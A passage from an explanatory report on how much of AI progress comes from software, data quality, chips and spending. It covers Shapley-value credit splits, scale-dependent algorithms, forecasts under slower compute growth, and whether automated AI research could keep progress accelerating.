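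Other studies disagree about whether small experiments pick the right dataset. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing text and found that scores from their smallest models, with 412 million parameters, had a correlation of 0.84 with scores from 7-billion-parameter models. The correlation rose to 0.98 for models with 2.8 billion parameters. Ardalani and colleagues, who measured loss instead of test scores, found that the best dataset changed with scale and that cleaning the text altered the exponents of the scaling law. They also found that stronger filtering did not consistently improve those exponents, and that deduplication saved far more compute than the reduction in text alone would suggest.

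Wang and colleagues describe a case in which the ranking of two datasets reversed as training continued. After 8 billion tokens, FineWeb-Edu led on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. After 380 billion tokens, the broader FineWeb dataset was ahead on HellaSwag and several other tests. Repetition can't explain the change, since FineWeb-Edu contains 1.3 trillion tokens, more than the training run used.

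The September 2026 experiment's estimate of the model's share could also be too low. Much of the work on architecture since 2019 has aimed to make large runs possible by keeping training stable or saving memory on long texts, and small runs on short texts gain almost nothing from it. Using the same tokeniser throughout also excluded any gains from better tokenisers. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that a poor tokeniser can raise training costs by 68%.

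Tuning adds more uncertainty. The researchers treated the peak learning rate as the most important setting. They used the developers' published rates for small models for OLMo-2 and fitted their own for the other recipes. They expect the true uncertainty in the model gains to be larger than their error ranges. The NanoGPT speedrun, which also kept its data fixed, improved 1.6-fold a year, which would compound to about 17-fold over six years. That is more than the 12-fold gain from data, though the speedrun's rate may not carry over to other models.

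The choice of tests favours some datasets. The Pile, which mixes web pages with research papers, code, legal opinions and patents, did much worse on OLMES than the older OpenWebText. Tests of programming or law might have reversed that result. Ultra-FineWeb's classifier was trained on textbooks and question-and-answer text, which are much closer to what OLMES tests.

Training data can resemble a test without containing its answers, and leaked answers seem to matter little in at least one filtered dataset. Li and colleagues retrained the model on DCLM-Baseline after removing text that overlapped with the MMLU and HellaSwag benchmarks. Its score rose slightly on both, from 51.8% to 52.7% on MMLU and from 77.9% to 78.4% on HellaSwag.

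The experiment also left out synthetic data and text written by paid experts, which are central to Beren's argument. Most of its datasets are different selections from Common Crawl, and developers will eventually run out of ways to improve their selection from a fixed stock of pages.

### How much older datasets differed

The comparison of older datasets in *DataComp-LM* suggests that data quality improved slowly for years. With 7-billion-parameter models and about 140 billion tokens, the scores were:

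| Dataset | CORE score |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 44.1 |

The first four differ by at most 2.7 points, less than the models gained from one doubling of compute. Gundlach and colleagues similarly conclude that, for runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, most historical web datasets differ in compute efficiency by at most a factor of 3. They therefore estimate that better data contributed at most a threefold gain up to 2023, and consider even that too uncertain to include in their total.

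DCLM-Baseline is well ahead of the other datasets. It scored 44.1, while FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9 with twice as many tokens and therefore twice the compute. If each doubling of compute adds 3.2 to 4.8 points, DCLM-Baseline's lead over C4 is equivalent to using about 4 to 8 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a claimed tenfold gain. These estimates fit the September 2026 result better than the range for older datasets does. Classifier filtering may have produced much of the gain in a short time, in which case the rate of 1.51 times a year is an average of slow progress and one large step.

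Comparisons with commercial models are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues' best model scored 57.1 on CORE, close to Llama 3 8B's 57.6, with 6.6 times less compute. But Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, far more than is efficient for a model that small. By the Chinchilla formula, the 6.6-fold difference in compute is equivalent to only about a fourfold difference between runs that balance model size and training data well.

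### Better text or better use of it

Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2 also seem to show a large gain from data. Gundlach assumes that OpenAI trained each GPT-2 model on 100 billion tokens. Using FineWeb-Edu, Karpathy matched the largest model's HellaSwag score with less than a third of that number, and the smallest model's score with less than a tenth.

Gundlach thinks much of this came from using the data better. OpenAI went over a small dataset many times, while Karpathy used new text throughout. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, was also trained on too many tokens for its size. It used about 800 tokens per parameter, 40 times the usual rule, so a developer could have cut most of its training with little loss in performance. OpenAI could have saved much of the compute without any filtering if it had collected more text of the same quality and balanced parameters and tokens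 well. Gundlach guesses that better data quality, with the size of the dataset fixed, accounted for a factor of 2 to 4.

FineWeb-Edu's advantage may partly reflect how it was tested. The dataset might suit HellaSwag particularly well, and Karpathy's runs were short, as was the run in which Wang and colleagues found FineWeb-Edu ahead.

Repetition can't explain the 12-fold gain in the September 2026 experiment, because a well-balanced run at 10¹⁹ FLOP would not have used up even the smallest dataset. The researchers also chose the balance separately for each dataset. Their result therefore suggests that data quality has a larger effect than Gundlach guessed, although it covers a newer dataset and different tests. Gundlach finds the case for data more convincing on specialised benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, than on general text prediction.

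## Adding up the shares

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, software accounts for between a quarter and three fifths of the growth in effective compute, depending on the estimate of software progress. Most of the rest comes from buying more chips and running them for longer. Better chips contribute 8% to 16%, and new number formats only 2% or 3%. These shares assume that software saves the same fraction of compute in small and large runs. If it doesn't, there is no single correct way to divide the credit, and forecasts that treat software and compute as separate trends could be badly wrong once compute growth slows.

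### How Shapley values divide the credit

Log shares work for effective compute because its factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Improvements in accuracy or loss are harder to divide among the factors, because a change usually helps less when the model is already good. The factor an analyst counts first therefore gets more of the credit.

Shapley values, from game theory, solve this by averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Suppose an old image classifier gets 60% of its test images right. A modern compute budget alone would raise that to 75%, modern software alone would raise it to 70%, and the two together would raise it to 80%.

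| Counted first | Credited to compute | Credited to software |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 15 points | 5 points |
| Software | 10 points | 10 points |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **12.5 points** | **7.5 points** |

Compute therefore gets 62.5% of the 20-point gain and software 37.5%. Three factors have six possible orders and four have 24, but the averaging works the same way.

Hardly anyone trains a 2012 design with a 2022 budget, so researchers usually have to predict the results of such mixed cases from a formula fitted to real models. Shapley values remove the effect of the order in which gains are counted, but any error in the formula carries over into the shares.

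### The published splits

Erdil and Besiroglu divided progress in image classification between algorithms, compute and data. For most pairs of well-known models, algorithms accounted for 25% to 70% of the gain in accuracy and compute for 30% to 55%, with data making up the rest. The share from algorithms was largest in the early years. It was 71% from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, which were trained on the same number of images, but only 25% from ResNeXt-101 to a later model, BiT-L. Epoch AI summarises the study as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data.

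The split hardly changes when Erdil and Besiroglu measure accuracy in log-odds, a scale on which going from 98% to 99% counts for much more than from 50% to 51%. The share of algorithms in the gain from AlexNet to ViT-e, one of the newest models in the study, falls from 42% to 40%.

Ho and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2024, using four factors: the number of parameters, the amount of data, how efficiently models use parameters, and how efficiently they use data. In the table, scaling is the sum of the first two factors, and software is the sum of the last two. Software here includes better data.

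| Comparison | Scaling | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher | 87% | 13% |

"Algorithmic progress in language models" attributes 60% to 95% of performance gains to scaling and 5% to 40% to algorithms. Its long-run trends, however, imply a larger share for software. Since 2014, software had improved by an extrapolated factor of 22,000 and training compute had grown about a million-fold, so software accounts for 42% of the combined gain on a log scale.

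The two results differ partly because the pairs are unusual. Only about a year separates the 2018 transformer from GPT-2, so software had little time to improve, while developers enormously increased the size of their models and datasets. Ho and colleagues also think that faster growth in compute best explains why software's share fell over time, since their fits show no slowdown in software progress after the transformer appeared. Anson Ho has since said that he would not put much weight on the fall.

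Other estimates are closer to an even split. In May 2025, Epoch AI's website gave algorithms a share of 35%, a figure that its *Trends in AI* page no longer includes. In the same month, a forecaster who was updating the timelines in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, put software's share at 55%. This follows from growth of 6.3 times a year in software and 4.5 times in compute:

$$\frac{\ln 6.3}{\ln 6.3 + \ln 4.5} = 55\%$$

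The forecaster first estimated software progress at about 4 times a year, after weighing the 2024 language-model study against comparisons between newer models. For example, DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and outperformed it with about a sixth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed fell by at least 2.8 times a year. The forecaster then raised the rate by a third on a log scale, from 4 to 6.3, because such comparisons could miss innovations that help large runs more than small ones. Both steps were rough judgements. Ho's own informal estimate at the time was about 50%, higher than Epoch's 35% because of gains from post-training.

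### All the factors in one table

The next table splits the growth in effective compute using the rates from the earlier sections. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, between the rates for all frontier models and for frontier language models alone. Each year, chips become 1.36 times as fast at a fixed number format, and new formats multiply speed by another 1.07 on average. Utilisation shows no trend. Dividing 4.5 by these two factors leaves a factor of 3.09, which comes from more chips and longer runs.

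The three software rates cover most of the range of central estimates. Small controlled experiments give about 1.6, the 2024 language-model study gives about 3, and Epoch AI's Anson Ho gives 10 as his best guess with post-training included. All of the shares are calculated from these rates.

| Factor | Growth a year | Share if software grows 1.6× | Share if software grows 3× | Share if software grows 10× |
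|---|---|---|---|---|
| More chips and longer runs | 3.09× | 57% | 43% | 30% |
| Chip quality, fixed format | 1.36× | 16% | 12% | 8% |
| Number format | 1.07× | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Utilisation | 1.00× | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Software | see column | 24% | 42% | 60% |
| **Growth in effective compute** | | **7.2×** | **13.5×** | **45×** |

Almost all the uncertainty in these shares comes from the growth rate of software. If software grows threefold a year, raising compute growth from 4 to 5 times a year lowers software's share only from 44% to 41%. Across Ho's 80% interval for software growth, 2 to 50 times a year, software's share ranges from 32% to 72%.

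The 4.5-fold growth in compute already includes the format row, so adding that row would count it twice. The entry for utilisation is zero because utilisation stays level as clusters grow. Keeping it level takes engineering, and the benefit of that work appears in the table under the number of chips.

Growth in measured capability provides a loose check on these shares. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores models on one scale, using the method that Ho, Denain and colleagues developed for combining benchmarks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that each 2.7-fold increase in compute adds about 6.5 points. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. If effective compute raises scores at the same rate, it must have grown 8.6-fold a year. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, software improved 1.9-fold and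 accounts for 30% of the growth on a log scale.

Software probably contributed more than that. The slope comes from models released at different dates, so it counts some gains from newer software as gains from compute. The largest known training runs have also grown more slowly than the trend since mid-2025, so software likely accounts for more of the recent rise in scores.

Multiplying yearly software gains over a long period can also overstate progress. Suppose training models to write code becomes ten times as efficient one year, and training them to do mathematics becomes ten times as efficient the next. The product is 100, but neither kind of training has become 100 times as efficient. Better price-performance makes every kind of training cheaper, so its gains compound more reliably.

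### Software compared with better chips

Most growth in training compute comes from spending, so the table mainly compares better methods with bigger budgets. The next table leaves out spending to compare technical progress alone. Its shares are again calculated by arithmetic, once with the 1.36-fold yearly gain in chip speed and once with Epoch's 1.49-fold gain in performance per dollar since 2023, which may include part of the gain from new formats.

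| Software growth a year | Software's share, chips at 1.36× | Software's share, chips at 1.49× |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 60% | 54% |
| 3× | 78% | 73% |
| 10× | 88% | 85% |

Even at the lowest rate, software has contributed slightly more than better chips.

Hardware and algorithms have contributed more equally in other areas of computing. Ho and colleagues cite a comparison by Koch and colleagues (2022) of programs that find the best solution to planning problems. Over about 20 years, computers became 20 times as fast. Better algorithms added a factor of 9 for linear programming problems and 50 for the harder kind, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. On a log scale, algorithms account for 42% of the total gain for the first kind and 57% for the second. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that hardware has been about twice as important as software in computer chess.

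Software gains of 3x or 10x a year would make AI a clear exception. But Koch and colleagues ran old and new programs on the same problems, which is closer to a controlled experiment than to a fit on historical models. In the small controlled experiments in AI, software accounts for 54% to 60% of the gains, close to the result for the harder planning problems.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses the same separation to compare a developer on a fixed budget with one at the frontier. Both get better chips and software, but only the frontier developer spends more each year. If software efficiency grows threefold a year and the other rates match those in the table, effective compute grows 4.4-fold a year for the fixed-budget developer and 13.5-fold for the frontier developer. After five years, the frontier developer has about 280 times as much effective compute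 as the fixed-budget developer.

How much that gap matters depends on how performance is measured. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any score with an upper limit, such as percent correct, the difference between the two models' scores eventually shrinks to nothing because both approach the limit. They also estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the compute. At that rate, a 280-fold gap would mean about 2.4 times as many errors. If the frontier model fails on 1% of tasks, the other fails on about 2.4%. That difference is small on a test but could matter a lot in a job with hundreds of steps.

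### When the credit cannot be divided

The lead author of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) is Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues use two simple formulas to show why scale matters. In both, $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute:

$$C = A \times T \qquad \text{or} \qquad C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

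The first is the usual definition of effective compute. The second is an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. With $T$ fixed, capability can never rise above $T^2$. These invented numbers show the difference:

| Algorithms, $A$ | Compute, $T$ | $A \times T$ | $\min(A, T) \times T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
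| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Suppose algorithms and compute both improve from 10 to 100. The first formula gives each a factor of 10, whichever improves first. The second also gives each a factor of 10 if compute grows first, but if algorithms improve first, they add nothing and compute gets the whole factor of 100. The shares in the second formula therefore depend on the order even after taking logarithms. Shapley values assign 75% to compute and 25% to algorithms, but this doesn't mean algorithms could have delivered their 25% alone.

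Under the second formula, measured software progress can also occur without any inventions. Nobody can observe $A$ directly, so researchers estimate it by dividing capability by compute. Economists measure productivity in much the same way, as the growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. Suppose $A$ stays at 1,000 while compute rises from 10 to 100. Capability goes from 100 to 10,000, so the ratio of capability to compute goes from 10 to 100. An analyst would record a tenfold software gain that came entirely from using more compute.

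Cunningham and colleagues overstate the evidence when they say the experiments on LSTMs and transformers show conclusively that the first formula is wrong, because the experiments were small and the largest gains are extrapolations. The experiments still give some idea of how far real software lies from either extreme. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as progress of 1.5 times a year in small runs and 2.5 times at the frontier, so on a log scale, a little over half of the frontier rate depends on the size of the run.

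If half of a threefold yearly gain depends on scale, crediting that half to compute cuts software's share in the combined table from 42% to 21%. The last step of the May 2025 estimate credited software with an allowance for scale-dependent innovations. Crediting that allowance to compute instead would lower software's share in that estimate from 55% to 41%.

### Why past algorithms may have favoured large runs

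Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have favoured methods for large runs because compute was growing. A company that expects to have several times as much compute next year has little reason to perfect a method that helps only at this year's scale. It has even less reason to design a method for a computer it will never own, since it couldn't test it.

They support this with a thought experiment. If algorithms improved without regard to the available hardware, researchers might by now know exactly which designs would produce superhuman AI and lack only the compute to run them. No such designs are known, so researchers seem to have looked for methods that suited the compute they had or would soon have.

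Economists call this directed technical change. If it is the right explanation, a long freeze in compute would redirect software progress towards smaller runs instead of stopping it. Past data can't show which explanation is right, because compute has grown throughout the period and the two explanations predict different outcomes only once that growth slows.

### What slower compute growth would do to forecasts

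In the May 2025 forecast, training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year through 2027. Growth then falls to 1.55-fold a year between 2028 and 2031 as investment reaches its limits.

The table shows what this would do to effective compute if software had been improving threefold a year. In each row, the part of software progress that depends on scale slows in proportion to compute growth on a log scale. The results are calculated from these assumptions.

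| Software progress | Growth a year, compute at 4.5× | Growth a year, compute at 1.55× | Growth a year, compute fixed | Years to gain 1,000-fold, compute at 1.55× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of scale | 13.5× | 4.7× | 3.0× | 4.5 |
| Half depends on scale | 13.5× | 3.2× | 1.7× | 6.0 |
| All depends on scale | 13.5× | 2.1× | 1.0× | 9.1 |

On the old trend, a thousandfold gain takes 2.7 years. All three rows fit that history equally well, so a forecaster could choose any of them and still be wrong about the 2030s by a factor of two.

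*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, makes an assumption like the one in the last row. It forecasts the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The forecast uses this rule:

$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}} \times \text{future compute growth}$$

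The past growth rates come from OpenAI's models, and future compute growth comes from its spending projections up to 2030. After that, compute grows at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030. Because software contributed to past horizon growth, the rule also slows software progress when compute growth slows. For example, if compute growth fell from 4.5-fold to 1.55-fold a year, a horizon that had doubled every six months would take about 21 months to double.

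The delay is greater for longer tasks because models reach those milestones later, so more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth has slowed. For the same reason, delays are longer when the forecast requires models to succeed 80% of the time.

Software progress could slow even if none of its gains depended on scale, because researchers also need compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers could run fewer large tests of new ideas than if the past trend had continued. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

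Software progress slows in the May 2025 forecast for another reason. The forecast assumes that the number of researchers at leading companies, adjusted for quality, was growing by about 50% a year, and that this growth will fall to 10% in the years after 2028.

### Whether research could find gains at fixed compute

Josephson argues that compute limits would slow software progress a great deal, because the benefits of the most valuable past innovations only became clear in large runs. Tom Davidson, who studies the possible effects of automating AI research, replies that researchers could test ideas on a small scale and extrapolate. He adds that progress has not slowed even though few training runs are at frontier scale. Josephson answers that even the leading companies' small experiments now use a lot of compute. A test on hundreds of H100s uses far more than most outside researchers can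 get.

DeepSeek-V3 is evidence both for and against the view that gains in efficiency depend on large amounts of compute. Export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips, but this did not prevent a large gain in efficiency. The final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, while Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million on the more powerful H100. However, Josephson notes that the most valuable methods DeepSeek used, such as its mixture-of-experts design, work best at scale.

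Gains from better data may depend less on scale. Developers could improve the tasks that models practise on during reinforcement learning without enlarging the training run, and AI systems might help design those tasks. Ho points out, though, that gains from data could depend on scale too.

The most optimistic argument is that AI systems will take over much of the research. Ho describes two ways they might get round a limit on training compute. They could find methods that make performance rise much more steeply with compute, including some that look poor in small tests, or they could find a great many improvements that work at any scale. He suspects that both are hard, because otherwise human researchers would already have made these discoveries, but he can't rule out that a huge number of capable AI researchers would succeed. He gives about a 15% chance that software improves by five orders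 of magnitude in a year.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate what it would take for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in training compute or human research staff. In their model, the product of three quantities has to be greater than 1:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency divided by growth in research effort | 1, if both triple each year |
| Extra research effort from one more ECI point | unknown |
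| ECI points gained from a 2.7-fold rise in software efficiency | 6.5 |

The unknown quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. One ECI point separates two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so the newer model would have to make research over 15% more productive than the older one did. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% a point, less than the 15% needed. They think the fourfold figure is too high, but that the effect of each point is growing.

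The answer depends heavily on the disputed rate of software progress. If software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, the first quantity rises from 1 to 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. Scale dependence makes the acceleration harder to sustain. In the formula $\min(A, T) \times T$, once algorithms are good enough for the available compute, improving them adds nothing to capability, and the third quantity is zero. Until compute grows, no amount of automated research can then keep the acceleration going.

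METR tested AI agents on a research task of this kind, speeding up training in the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars on a run. Human contributors, by comparison, needed about $2,500 worth of work for each further 1% of speed. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that agents quickly use up the easy improvements. The agents' results come from a single run on one small model, and more capable agents might get further before they stall.
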